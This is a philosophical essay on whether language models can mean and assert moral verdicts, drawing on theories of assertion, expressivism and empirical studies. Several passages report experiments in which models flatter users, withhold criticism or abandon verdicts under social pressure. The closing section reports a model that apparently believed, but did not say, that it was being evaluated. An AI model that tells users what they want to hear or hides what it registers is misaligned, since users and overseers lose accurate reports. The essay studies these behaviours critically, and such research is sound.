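Whether a language model can mean "wrong" depends largely on whose decisions fix the word's meaning. Chrisman notes that a theory has to specify whether a word's role belongs mainly to individuals or to a linguistic community. If it belongs to the community, a model can borrow the meaning of "wrong" just as it borrows the meaning of "Madrid". In that case, the two models' replies contradict each other even if neither model ever decides anything.

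If moral words have to play their role in the individual's own thinking, whether a model's moral words have moral meaning depends on whether the model makes decisions. A chatbot that comments on a user's past has nothing to decide about the diary. That alone doesn't rule out a moral judgment, since we can judge that Brutus was wrong to kill Caesar without having any decision to make about it. But we also use the concept of wrongness to decide what to do ourselves, and a system that never decided anything could not use it that way. So if Keshet's view that sampling is not choosing extends to everything a model does, it would imply that a model's own "wrong" lacks this kind of meaning.

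This question is less hypothetical now that many models work as agents that open files and send messages. Suppose a user asks an agent to find out where their partner was on Friday, and the partner's diary is in a folder the agent can read. If the internal state that leads the agent to write "It is wrong to read someone's diary" also makes it less likely to open the file, the agent has something like the step from "wrong" to action. But it might leave the file alone for an unrelated reason, such as training to refuse requests that mention private documents. To rule this out, researchers would have to change the internal state, as they did with the representation of the board in Othello-GPT, and see whether the verdict and the behaviour change together.

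Even a positive result would establish only the causal link. On the normative reading, the agent would also have to be committed to leaving the diary closed, and reading it anyway would have to be a failure on its part. This is a problem for the order of questions in the precondition argument. If a state has moral content only because of its role in a system's decisions, we can't settle whether a model has moral content before asking whether it decides anything.

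### Morality "in concept"

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, argue that models have already learned the morality of the society that produced their training text. Their theory of meaning starts with experiences that signify other experiences, as a loud noise signifies a threat to an animal. On this theory, the concept of fairness consists of everything that fairness signifies and everything that signifies it. No individual settles these connections, which come from a long history of groups fighting over what counts as fair. Written text preserves much of that history, so a model that learns the patterns in the text grasps morality "in concept".

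Pock and colleagues contrast this with trying to give each value one fixed content. They think nobody can do this, because a value has no content apart from its changing connections, so they don't think models lack a moral content that people have. They also think that training a model on human ratings mostly removes moral outlooks it already contained and leaves those of its trainers. If a model says it is fine to help a friend spread fake news, we might take this as evidence of a moral outlook that exists in society, instead of correcting it at once.

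This is a plausible account of what pretraining provides. A model trained on the texts of both invented communities could presumably tell us that one would condemn the diary reader and the other would not. But an anthropologist could tell us the same without having a view on whether reading the diary was wrong. To judge the act, one has to take a side, at least for the moment. Pock and colleagues say that models don't prioritise contexts in the way that intentional agents do, and compare a model to a machine that explores all possible meanings at once. On the practical-role view, such a model has learned how others use "wrong" but does not yet use the word to decide anything. Later training, which Pock and colleagues regard as a loss, may change this by making a model favour one outlook, and so may bring it closer to having moral views of its own.

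Their theory defines meaning as a relation between experiences, and they count the tokens that a model processes as part of its "phenomenal world". They intend the theory to hold whether or not models are conscious, so "experience" must cover anything a system can take in and relate to something else. Meaning then requires little, and grasping morality "in concept" is less of an achievement than it sounds. They also consider the objection that any meaning in a model is only meaning that we ascribe to it, and reply that the same is true of people. But some of our reasons for thinking that other people mean things, such as their similarity to us, don't apply to a neural network.

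Finally, a record of how people use "wrong" may not be a good guide to what is wrong. In another of Sinhababu's cases, you suppose that racism, sexism and class prejudice have influenced moral words more than anything else throughout history. You would not conclude that racism is right. Pock and colleagues accept much of this. They say that society is unjust and that cultures with strong oral traditions are poorly represented in digital text, and they see these as reasons for some further training. But choosing which parts of the record to keep requires moral arguments, and a model can't get those from its grasp of morality "in concept" alone.

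### Essays nobody has read

ChatGPT called Guinzburg's essay "stunning" without having read it, which would have been odd for a person to do too. Someone who says "The soup is delicious" implies that they have tasted it. Someone who says "The soup isn't delicious" implies the same, so the implication doesn't come from the praise. A person who hasn't tried the soup has to say something like "It's supposed to be delicious." Stone and Stojnić hold that calling an essay "stunning" similarly requires having read it. They are less sure that "clear" and "intimate", which ChatGPT also used, depend on the speaker's own appraisal.

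Unlike "stunning," "wrong" is a word we can apply to something we haven't seen, like a massacre. A friend who hears about the diary over the phone can say it was wrong to read it, if they know the relevant facts, such as whether the partner had agreed. A chatbot that has received the user's confession may know as much as the friend. If it condemned the user before learning what they had done, its verdict would be as empty as the praise for the unread essay, but only because it lacked information.

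People who have never been tortured can judge that torture is wrong, so a moral judgment doesn't seem to require experience of the particular harm. Some people would say that nobody can really understand what is wrong with betrayal unless they have trusted someone, and perhaps that is true of a full understanding. A moral judgment might still require some experience of being harmed, or of caring about something, but the way we use "wrong" doesn't show that it does.

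"Wrong" and "stunning" are more alike in that listeners take an unqualified use of either word to be the speaker's own verdict. "It was wrong, but I have no view about whether it was" sounds about as strange as "It's stunning, but I haven't read it." A chatbot could avoid seeming to give its own verdict by replying, "Most people would say that it was wrong to read your partner's diary," which is a claim about most people.

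## Whether a model can itself mean and assert a moral claim

Even if the diary reply has its ordinary meaning, the model may not mean it, just as Stone and Stojnić's stitching program would not mean what it produces. To mean the reply, a model needs something more than words with their ordinary meaning, and it may need still more to assert it.

### Grice's three intentions

Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, breaks Grice's analysis of speaker meaning into three clauses. Suppose a friend, rather than a chatbot, tells the user that reading the diary was wrong. The friend means this if the friend intends:

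1. that the user come to believe it was wrong,
2. that the user recognise this intention, and
3. that the user come to believe it partly because they recognise the intention.

In Leighton's example, someone who blurts out "Fire!" in a theatre because of a nervous tic has no such intentions, even if the audience runs for the exits. The second and third clauses exclude less obvious cases. A friend who leaves an article about privacy on the user's kitchen table, hoping the user will draw the moral unprompted, satisfies only the first clause. A friend who openly shows the user a photograph of the partner in tears also satisfies the second, but maybe not the third, since the photograph could change the user's mind whatever the friend wanted.

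A chatbot can satisfy the first clause only if some internal state is directed at what the user ends up believing. The planning experiments found states directed at coming words, not at the user's beliefs. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) point to "function vectors", internal states that represent a task such as translating into Spanish or finding a word's opposite. Researchers can start or interrupt the task by changing the state, so the state works a little like an intention. But a model could have the task of giving a verdict without any aim concerning the user's beliefs.

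The other clauses are harder to satisfy because they involve thoughts about the user's thoughts. Williams and Bayne described models' ability to reason about other minds as brittle at best, though they were discussing models that are now old. Even a model that passed every test of this ability would need to use it when writing the reply to satisfy the clauses.

Grice's conditions may be too demanding for people, too. Leighton mentions a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie, presumably without intending anyone to recognise an intention. The third clause also looks doubtful for moral talk. A friend who says the reading was wrong because the partner had trusted the user not to look usually hopes the explanation itself will persuade the user. It would be strange to conclude that the friend didn't mean it. So a chatbot that failed only the third clause might still mean what it said,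 but one with no aim concerning the user would be more like the person with the tic.

### What an assertion demands

People usually give moral verdicts by asserting them, and philosophers disagree about what assertion demands of a speaker.

| Account | What it demands | What the diary reply would need |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | The speaker believes the claim, or at least can have beliefs about such things | A model capable of moral beliefs |
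| Knowledge | The speaker is subject to the rule "Assert only what you know" | Something that makes the rule apply to the model |
| Commitment | The speaker takes on a duty to defend the claim or withdraw it | A model bound by what it said earlier |
| Sanctions | Other people can penalise the speaker for breaking the rules | Something the model can lose |

Liars assert things they don't believe, so defenders of the first account usually require only the capacity to believe. The knowledge account allows for false and ignorant assertions because someone can break a rule and still be subject to it, as a footballer who handles the ball is still playing football. But we still need to know what makes the rule apply to a speaker. It might be that the speaker understands the rule, accepts it, or can suffer for breaking it, so this account tends to reduce to one of the others.

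The case that chatbots make assertions is strongest on the commitment account. Williams and Bayne note that chatbots defend their claims when challenged, explain them, mostly avoid contradicting them in the next sentence, and retract them when shown to be wrong. Leighton distinguishes responding to norms in this way from owning them, which means treating one's claims as commitments for which others can hold one to account. On Leighton's view, models respond to norms without owning them, and that is enough to take part in a conversation. But if assertion requires ownership, responding to norms isn't enough to assert that someone did wrong.

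### Having something to lose

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for assertion. A speaker's outputs must have descriptive functions, roughly the function of being true or informative, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. Butlin and Viebahn argue that a model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement, and that a model further trained for correctness may meet the first but still fails the second.

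According to Williams and Bayne, Butlin and Viebahn place three conditions on sanctions. The audience must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Users can track a chatbot's reliability, and training on human ratings arguably makes some models sensitive to that. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that anything is bad for a current chatbot, because this would probably require it to be conscious or to care about something. They compare it to a thermometer with a button for reporting bad readings. After enough complaints, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself, but we wouldn't say that it had been punished or that it had been asserting the temperature.

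Their first requirement is harder to meet for moral verdicts than for geography. Engineers have no answer key for the diary, so the function of the verdict may only be to satisfy raters. A model might then be able to assert that Madrid is the capital of Spain and be unable to assert that the reading was wrong. (Some philosophers think that moral sentences don't describe anything even when people use them, and they would need to reword the requirement for everyone.)

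Williams and Bayne reply that the features that make something an assertion come in degrees. A toddler asked what she did today might answer, "Zoo!" She has a shaky grasp of her words and of other people's minds, and losing credibility isn't bad for her in any robust sense, but her answer is clearly on the way to being an assertion. They call it a "proto-assertion" and put chatbots in the same category, though for a different mix of reasons. They deny that the thermometer therefore qualifies too, because it cannot explain its readings or switch between stating, joking and asking. They also suggest that a system trained on text may find "wrong" easier to grasp than "red", since moral concepts seem to depend less on the senses.

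Green and Michel object that asserting, like promising or betting, doesn't come in degrees. This seems too strict, because we hold a seven-year-old to her claims more than a toddler and less than an adult. But a user who wants to know whether anyone stands behind the verdict learns little from the label "proto-assertion". It could apply both to a system that understands a great deal but has nothing to lose and to one that understands little but cares very much about being caught saying something false.

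### Respect between speakers

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that assertion depends on an attitude toward the listener. Almotahari uses "assertion" for a particular way of passing on knowledge, in which speaker and listener cooperate and the speaker in effect gives their word. The argument runs as follows:

1. Cooperative speakers have "discursive respect". They are disposed to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation, and to speak accordingly.
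2. Present-day models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. Asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge as speakers do in the best cases of assertion.
5. That ability requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So present-day models cannot assert anything.

Almotahari supports the second step with a point about fairness. If two people are working together and one respects the other, the other ought to return the respect, or else they are "mooching". You owe an explanation to a person you walk away from in mid-sentence, but you owe nothing to a chatbot if you close the browser tab while it is still answering. Almotahari concludes that since we owe chatbots no discursive respect, they have none for us. Some users feel they should be polite to chatbots, which Almotahari compares to the discomfort of gamers who have to hurt a virtual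 dog.

A user's closing the tab may show less than this. If a chatbot's only goal is for users to get what they came for, a user who leaves with the answer hasn't disregarded that goal. Almotahari also allows that an adult can show a young child discursive respect without the child owing it in return, because the adult is a caretaker. A chatbot might likewise show its users discursive respect without being owed any in return.

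Almotahari says we owe chatbots nothing because nobody can make them feel small or harm them in similar ways. That would make vulnerability the thing they lack. But the definition of discursive respect mentions only a disposition to weigh the listener's goal and act on it, and something might have that disposition even if nobody could wrong it. Almotahari would answer that a disposition that creates no duty to reciprocate doesn't play the same role in conversation. This answer makes vulnerability part of respect, which the argument needed to establish.

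A more direct way to test the second step is to ask whether a chatbot is disposed to give users correct verdicts. If it tells people they did nothing wrong because they would like to hear it, it fails that test, regardless of what we owe the chatbot.

### Truth, rightness and sincerity

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that people who speak in order to reach an understanding implicitly claim that what they say is true, that it is right by norms the listener could accept, and that they are sincere. In his account, these claims depend respectively on the speaker's relations to the natural world, to a shared social world and to their own inner life. Monti (2026) argues in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* that chatbots have none of these relations, so they give a communicative performance without full communicative competence.

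The claim to rightness seems to matter most for the diary reply. Monti thinks judgments of rightness depend on relationships among people who live together as peers, and a chatbot isn't the user's peer. A chatbot also cannot question the norms it works under. If its developers ban a word, Monti says, it can neither use the word nor contest the ban. Monti allows that better explanations would help, because a chatbot that could show which training sources had influenced a verdict would at least treat the user as someone owed reasons.

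The case is weakest on sincerity, where Monti states without much argument that models have no inner states for their words to match. Habermas's test of sincerity is whether a speaker's actions are consistent with the states they claim to have, and this test can be applied to models that act as agents. Models also have internal states that can be compared with their words. Williams and Bayne describe an experiment by Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns of activity in two models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting this activity made the models treat false statements as true and true statements as false. A model with states like these could output something inconsistent with them, whether or not it has any experience.

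As for rightness, a complete outsider can point out that we are breaking our own rules, and we can assess the criticism on its merits. Monti is probably right that a chatbot is not a partner in working out what the rules should be, but claiming that someone broke an existing rule seems to require less.

### Who would be speaking

If someone or something asserts the diary reply, it could be the network, a character the network plays, or the company that runs the network.

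The network is an odd candidate for the speaker, because the same weights produce replies in many conversations at once. In one of them, a user may have asked for a speech defending people who read other people's diaries. If the network asserted everything in these replies, it would constantly contradict itself.

In 2023 the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and two colleagues proposed thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. In one of their examples, a chatbot says it has thought of an object for a game of twenty questions, and names one when the user gives up. If the user regenerates that answer, the chatbot may name a different object that fits its earlier answers equally well, so it had never settled on one. A chatbot that receives the diary confession might similarly be able to continue as a stern adviser or an indulgent one, depending on the first few words of its reply. On this account,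 the stern adviser condemns the user as one character in a play condemns another, and the network that produces the adviser's lines need not condemn anyone.

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) treats these conversations as make-believe in which we pretend that the chatbot is someone who can assert things. Williams and Bayne object that, on this view, a chatbot differs from a calculator only in being a better prop. The diary and the user are also real, which is awkward for the view. Mallory allows us to use claims from the make-believe in real life, and compares chatbots to measuring instruments, which can inform us without asserting anything. This comparison works well for factual claims, because we can find out what an instrument is reliable about. But a chatbot's moral verdicts may be reliable only about what its raters would have said.

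The remaining option is that the program speaks for its makers. The philosopher Philip Nickel compares this to a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She says the words, but he is responsible for them. Green and Michel describe a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and stands behind whatever it issues. Williams and Bayne reply that nobody plays this role in an ordinary chatbot conversation, since nobody at the company has heard of the user's diary. They add a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. If a proxy reads out a script, it only passes on someone else's words, which hardly describes a system that composes its own replies. If it is free to interpret its principal's views, it makes its own assertions about what the principal thinks, and so has to meet all the usual requirements for assertion.

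According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a German medical practice liable for misleading claims that its website chatbot made to consumers, and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. But liability doesn't establish who the speaker was, since owners can also be liable for what their dogs do. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that treating chatbots as proxies leaves a gap in responsibility for what they say, and that we must therefore either deny that they speak or broaden our notion of responsibility.

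The character seems the best of the three candidates for the speaker of the diary reply, because it at least addresses this user about this act. How far it counts as a speaker depends partly on how consistent its verdicts are with one another.

### What sincerity could be

A sincere speaker says what they think. Researchers can't look up what a model thinks, so they compare its replies to users with its output elsewhere. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares models' replies to people who describe their own conduct with the same models' independent verdicts on that conduct. The verdicts and replies differed significantly for every model, and the replies tended to soften or withhold criticism.

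In a person, we might call this tact or, if it went far enough, insincerity. Both descriptions assume that the independent verdict is the real one. But a model's independent verdict might be just another role, that of an examiner instead of a confidant. We would have better grounds for calling the softer reply insincere if the harsher verdict also matched the model's internal states and its actions as an agent.

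Apologies raise the same difficulty. A chatbot that withdraws its verdict often says it is sorry. The paper *beyond bullshit* argues that chatbots can offer only rote apologies, because they lack the capacities that a proper apology requires.

### Verdicts that change

Many experiments use posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 of these dilemmas, then reworded them without changing the conflict. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, hardly more than running the same text again did. Retelling the story from another point of view, such as the third person, changed 24.3%. Verdicts were least stable in morally ambiguous cases, where people might waver too.

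*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) tested whether models side with whoever is asking. Klem and Peters adapted a method from *ELEPHANT* (2025) and used 1,000 conflicts in which forum users had judged the poster not at fault. Each conflict had a second version told by the other party. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. The model had to say whether the person asking was at fault, and the researchers counted how often it cleared both parties.

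DeepSeek's model cleared both parties in 43% of pairs through the company's public chat website and in 82.3% through its interface for programmers. The higher figure may exaggerate the inconsistency, because the model was given only one side at a time and had only two answers to choose from. But both conditions used the same stories, so the stories can't explain the difference. Companies often add instructions on their public websites. If such instructions caused the difference, the company partly shaped the character that gives the verdict.

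A changed verdict is worrying when the user has only asked "Are you sure?", but it can be a good sign when the user gives a good reason. If the user adds that the partner had asked them to read the diary, the chatbot should withdraw its criticism. On the commitment account, withdrawing a claim for a good reason is part of what asserting it involves.

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) pressured nine models by citing experts or the majority without giving reasons. On moral questions, the pressure moved models away from answers that matched the benchmark in 37.1% of cases, and from answers that didn't match to ones that did in 36.8%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models cannot tell good moral pressure from bad. However, the models' first answers matched the benchmark only about half the time, which is no better than chance on questions with two options, so the questions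 or their labels may be part of the problem. The result is therefore stronger evidence that models yield to pressure than that they can't tell good pressure from bad.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, controlled for changes in a model's moral verdict that would have happened anyway. In one of their 240 moral scenarios, someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend because the friend is dangerously allergic to them. Huang and Cai wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, using "wrong" in some runs and "acceptable" in others. The user then stated an opinion, challenged the verdict or made a neutral remark. In the peanut case, a contrary opinion from the user raised the probability that the model Hermes-3 would abandon the verdict written for it from 0.12 to 0.94.

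They repeated the test on 741 versions of models saved at different points in training. Most of the 30 series of models already yielded to users before their chatbot training, and that training made some yield more and others less. So raters who reward flattery can't fully explain the yielding. A base model may yield because it predicts how a conversation would go, and people give way in many conversations. That would fit the role-play account. However, a researcher wrote the verdicts that the models dropped, so dropping them counts less against the models than dropping their own verdicts would.

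Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, had eight models answer 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, and later told each model, falsely, that its previous answer had been a different one. GPT-4o then preferred the false answer to its real one in 90% of trials, compared with 12% for the newer GPT-5.4 and 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Adopting the false answer is sometimes reasonable, because a chatbot without a record of an earlier conversation has to rely on what the user says about it. But in a test of four of the models, removing the word "your" from the false report had a large effect, making them significantly less likely to adopt the answer.

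Models that had adopted an answer falsely attributed to them then received an argument for their original one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept the false answer in 47% of these cases, and GPT-4o in 26%. Chatbots look like speakers who stand by their assertions partly because they stick to earlier claims when challenged, but the answers they kept in these trials were ones they had never given.

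## What state of mind a moral judgment is, and whether a model could be in it

A hypocrite can tell a friend that it was wrong to read the diary, and mean it in Grice's sense, without judging that it was wrong. A chatbot might be in the same position. To find out, we need to know what the hypocrite lacks. Philosophers disagree about whether the missing state is a belief about the act or an attitude against it.

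### Belief or disapproval

Cognitivists hold that moral judgments are beliefs, which can be true or false. Shiller's *The Unity of Moral Attitudes* gives the example "It is wrong to collect trophies of endangered species". According to cognitivists, someone who judges this ascribes the property of wrongness to collecting such trophies. Cognitivists disagree about what this property is but agree that the judgment is true only if collecting the trophies has it.

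Noncognitivists think that judging an act wrong is having an attitude against it, which moves the person to act, rather than ascribing a property to it. Expressivists add that the word "wrong" gets its meaning from the attitude speakers use it to express. Among expressivists, A. J. Ayer described this attitude as emotional disapproval, Allan Gibbard as a plan, and Simon Blackburn as a practical state that people make public to coordinate their lives.

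Expressivists say that "Murder is wrong" expresses disapproval of murder. Their view is easy to confuse with subjectivism, which says that the sentence means "I disapprove of murder". If subjectivism were true, we could refute a moral claim by showing that the speaker didn't really disapprove. Woods (2014), in *Expressivism and Moore's Paradox*, explains how expressivists usually avoid this consequence. Someone who says that Madison is in Wisconsin expresses a belief, but the sentence is about Madison, not the belief. Expressivists say that moral sentences express disapproval in the same way. Woods, following the philosopher Mark Schroeder, calls this the parity thesis.

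### The Frege-Geach problem

The best-known objection to expressivism comes from the philosopher Peter Geach, who drew on a point of Gottlob Frege's about sentences that occur without anyone asserting them. Geach's example was about lying, but the diary will do:

1. Reading someone's diary is wrong.
2. If reading someone's diary is wrong, then getting your little brother to read it is wrong.
3. So getting your little brother to read it is wrong.

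This argument is valid, and cognitivists can easily explain why. The same claim appears on line 1 and after "if" on line 2, so the conclusion follows as it would in an argument about the weather.

Expressivists have more trouble. Someone who sincerely says line 1 expresses disapproval of reading diaries. But a person who sees nothing wrong with reading diaries can accept line 2, so the words after "if" don't express disapproval. If the meaning of "wrong" is the disapproval it expresses, the word seems to change meaning between the two lines. The argument would then be no better than this one: "There is a bat in the cave. If there is a bat in the cave, someone has been playing cricket there. So someone has been playing cricket there."

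Blackburn once proposed that line 2 also expresses disapproval, but of combining two attitudes, disapproving of reading diaries and not disapproving of getting your little brother to do it. Anyone who accepts the first two lines and rejects the third has the combination they disapprove of. Critics reply that this is a moral failing, like hypocrisy, whereas accepting the premises of a valid argument and rejecting its conclusion is a logical mistake.

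Shiller instead draws a comparison with daydreams. A daydream about a horse doesn't help us keep track of horses, but it is still about a horse because it uses a concept that has this function in perception and belief. Shiller suggests that the concept of wrongness similarly has the function of directing action in simple judgments such as line 1, and that it can also appear after "if", or in a hope that we did nothing wrong, without having any function there. This explains what the more complicated thoughts are made of, but Shiller doesn't try to justify our reasoning with them, so the account doesn't explain why rejecting line 3 would be a mistake.

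A chatbot can easily complete the little-brother argument, but we learn little from this about whether it makes moral judgments, because the inference has the same form whatever "wrong" means. On Shiller's account, we would have to find out whether the state that appears in the model's "if" sentences also has the function of directing action elsewhere. A state in a language model could acquire that function in training, if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that training gives internal states their functions.

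### What each theory requires of a model

On a cognitivist view, a model that judges the user's act wrong must believe that the act was wrong, but it does not need to be against anything. The judgment depends on the belief's content, since some part of the belief has to mean "wrong". Cognitivists can disagree about whether that meaning comes from, for example, a causal history or a role in reasoning.

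An expressivist, by contrast, holds that disapproval is what makes a thought about reading someone's diary a moral one. The person doesn't disapprove by first grasping a moral content and then accepting it. As Woods notes, the object of the disapproval is the act of reading the diary, not the proposition that reading it is wrong. So an expressivist would require the model to have a state with ordinary content, about a diary and someone reading it, and for this state to play the role that disapproval plays in people. A system with no such attitudes would have no moral meaning of its own, though its sentences might still have a public moral meaning, which the attitudes of English speakers would explain.

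Dogkas, in *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism*, tries to apply expressivism to models without giving them attitudes. In this view, models have no moral beliefs, and their moral sentences express a statistical average of the attitudes in their training text. But an average of attitudes need not be anyone's attitude. If half of a town approves of hunting and half disapproves, the average is indifference, which nobody in the town may feel. A table of survey results summarises people's attitudes too, but we wouldn't say that the table expresses disapproval. A model's moral sentences, as Dogkas describes them, seem closer to reports of other people's attitudes than to expressions of them. Dogkas's case against moral beliefs also relies heavily on Searle's Chinese room argument, so it shares that argument's weaknesses.

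### The amoralist and the inverted commas

Motivational internalism is the view that whoever sincerely judges an act wrong is, at least normally, moved to some degree not to do it. Expressivists have a simple explanation for this, since on their view the judgment is itself a motivating attitude. Cognitivists have to choose among three claims that don't fit together easily:

- Moral judgments are beliefs.
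- Moral judgments motivate by themselves.
- Beliefs motivate only when combined with a desire.

Some cognitivists, called externalists, reject the second claim and say that most of us avoid what we think is wrong because we also want to be decent. Others, such as Michael Smith, keep a weaker form of internalism, in which a moral judgment motivates people insofar as they are rational.

Externalists often appeal to the amoralist, an imaginary person who can tell right from wrong as well as anyone but doesn't care at all. The amoralist agrees that it is wrong to read someone's diary, can explain why, and would still read one without hesitation. If such a person is possible, then someone can make a moral judgment without being motivated by it.

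In 1952, R. M. Hare offered internalists a reply. He thought people like the amoralist may be using "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong. We sometimes do this too, as when a visitor who has no objection to pork says "Around here, eating pork is wrong." On this reply, the amoralist knows our moral opinions well but doesn't share them.

The reply is convincing only if we have a reason, apart from the amoralist's lack of motivation, to think that the word is in inverted commas. Otherwise internalists could dismiss every counterexample in the same way.

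These disagreements matter for models because a model might give excellent moral verdicts that had no influence on its own behaviour. An externalist could say that it still judges the acts it calls wrong to be wrong. A strict internalist would deny this. Under the weaker form of internalism, such a model could make moral judgments but would be irrational.

### "Murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it"

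Woods uses a puzzle about belief to test whether moral words express disapproval. G. E. Moore observed that it is very odd to say "It's raining but I don't believe that it's raining", even though both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that asserting something commits the speaker to believing it, and this speaker then denies believing it. Other ways of expressing a state of mind can be just as odd when the speaker denies being in that state, as in "Go Red Sox! I don't support the Red Sox".

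Woods argues that three claims cannot all be true:

1. Moral assertions express attitudes such as disapproval in exactly the same way that other assertions express beliefs.
2. If an assertion expresses a state of mind, it sounds incoherent when the speaker goes on to deny being in that state.
3. "Murder is wrong, but I don't disapprove of it" does not sound incoherent in this way.

Woods says that we wouldn't trust the speaker of that last sentence with our children, but we know what they are saying. Woods therefore rejects the first claim, the parity thesis. If Woods is right, calling murder wrong would suggest that the speaker disapproves of it, but would not express disapproval in the expressivist's sense.

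Toppinen (2014), in *Expressivism and Moore's Paradox*, replies that the sentence sounds acceptable because "wrong" has common uses that don't express an attitude, including reports of what a society condemns. If we rule these out, the incoherence returns. Toppinen's example is a speaker who calls murder wrong, explains that this implies weighty reasons against committing it, and then denies being against it at all. Woods had already objected that "delicious" also has an inverted-commas use, but "Broccoli is delicious, but I don't like it" sounds incoherent. Toppinen answers that such uses are rarer for "delicious" and so come less easily to mind. Woods's later reply, *Expressivism Worth the Name*, points out that "wrong" is not ambiguous the way "bat" is, so an expressivist must also explain what its different uses have in common.

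Both sides were relying on how these sentences sounded to them. In *Moral and Moorean Incoherencies*, Soria-Ruiz and Franzén (2023) tested such sentences on other English speakers in four studies. Each participant judged whether each of 16 sentences made sense. The sentences were about murder, volunteering, eating meat and "what she did", so that the results would not depend only on people's opinions of murder. Some were in the first person, like Woods's example, and others were about someone else, as in "Murder is wrong but Bill doesn't disapprove of it". If "wrong" expresses the speaker's disapproval, only the first-person sentences should sound odd.

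| Study | First-person sentence of interest | Participants analysed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | "Murder is wrong but I don't think that it is wrong" | 49 of 80 | Less acceptable than the version about someone else, with no detectable difference between "wrong" and "common" |
| 1 | "Murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it" | 48 of 80 | Less acceptable than the version about someone else, but the gap was smaller than with "think"; acceptance did not differ from chance |
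| 2 | The same, with "under any circumstance" added to both halves | 53 of 100 | The same pattern, with acceptance below chance but no detectable change in the gap from Study 1 |
| 3 | "Murder is wrong, that's my opinion, but I don't disapprove of it" | 54 of 60 | The same pattern, with acceptance below chance and a larger gap than in Study 1 |

Study 2 checked whether people were reading "wrong" as "usually wrong", and found no evidence that this mattered. Study 3 tested Toppinen's idea by adding "That's my opinion", which rules out the possibility that the speaker is reporting someone else's view. Adding it made the denial of disapproval sound worse, as Toppinen would expect.

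The comparison between "disapprove" and "think" is less secure. In the three main studies, the researchers excluded anyone who accepted more than half of the first-person "think" sentences or rejected more than half of those about other people. This guaranteed a large gap for "think" among those who remained. The researchers applied no similar rule to "disapprove", so its smaller gap, which supports Woods, may partly be a result of the exclusions. The exclusions also make it harder to compare Study 1, which lost 40% of its participants, with Study 3, which lost 10%.

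The gap for "disapprove" itself appeared in all three main studies, so listeners seem to infer that a person who calls an act wrong disapproves of it. This doesn't establish expressivism, since a cognitivist can say that the inference rests on what we know about people. But users probably make the same inference about a chatbot. If the chatbot has nothing like disapproval, "It was wrong to read your partner's diary" may mislead them about its state of mind, even if the sentence is true.

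### Whether a model only reports what others call wrong

Perhaps a model only ever uses moral words in inverted commas, to report what other people would say. Pretraining teaches it how other people use "wrong", and its reply about the diary might mean only "People would call that wrong".

Someone who uses "wrong" in inverted commas has beliefs about other people's opinions, so a critic who thinks that models have no beliefs cannot accept this proposal. A defender of it must also specify whose opinions the model reports. People disagree about eating meat, for example, so "It is wrong" would be a poor report of public opinion. The defender could answer that the verdict reflects what the raters liked or what the company wanted. But if a verdict counts as a report whenever someone agrees with it, the proposal is as hard to refute as the internalist's dismissal of the amoralist.

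Asking a model won't settle whether it has made a moral judgment. In Study 3, the phrase "that's my opinion" ruled out reports because people normally use it to speak for themselves. A chatbot can add the phrase to any verdict because it has learned from text where people put it.

How a model answers differently worded questions is slightly more informative. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Claude on documents about its constitution, in which the company Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. They then asked some questions as "What does Claude think?" and others as "What do you think?" The answers differed, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. So a model can describe a character's values without giving the same values as its own. This is like the difference between reporting a moral view and holding one, although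 the answers to the "you" questions could also be reports, perhaps of how AI systems usually talk in fiction.

A model's conduct is a better test of whether it makes moral judgments or only reports other people's. An anthropologist who learns that a community condemns whistling indoors has no reason to stop whistling at home. Similarly, if a model's moral statements only report what people think, changing the verdicts it gives users shouldn't change how it acts, unless it also has an aim that makes other people's opinions matter, such as avoiding their disapproval.

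### What would count as belief or disapproval

A belief is more than a representation, since someone who wonders whether the diary was locked represents it as locked without believing it. If a model believed something, we would expect the same state to affect what it says, infers and does, and to survive irrelevant changes. The experiments in which models adopted moral answers falsely attributed to them are evidence against stable moral beliefs, at least in those models and on those dilemmas.

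Researchers already describe some internal states of models as beliefs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an internal vector in words, and another to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewarded both copies for making the rebuilt vector match the original. The researchers examined Claude Opus 4.6 with this method before its release, and found cases in which Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was being evaluated.

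The training didn't directly reward descriptions for being accurate, so the researchers checked these cases with independent methods. "Believed" is a stronger word than the decoding alone supports, because a vector might encode the possibility of a test even if the model doesn't believe it is being tested. Researchers could still use the method to study moral judgment by looking for a description such as "what the user did was wrong" when the written reply is reassuring, then checking whether the state it describes affects anything else the model does.

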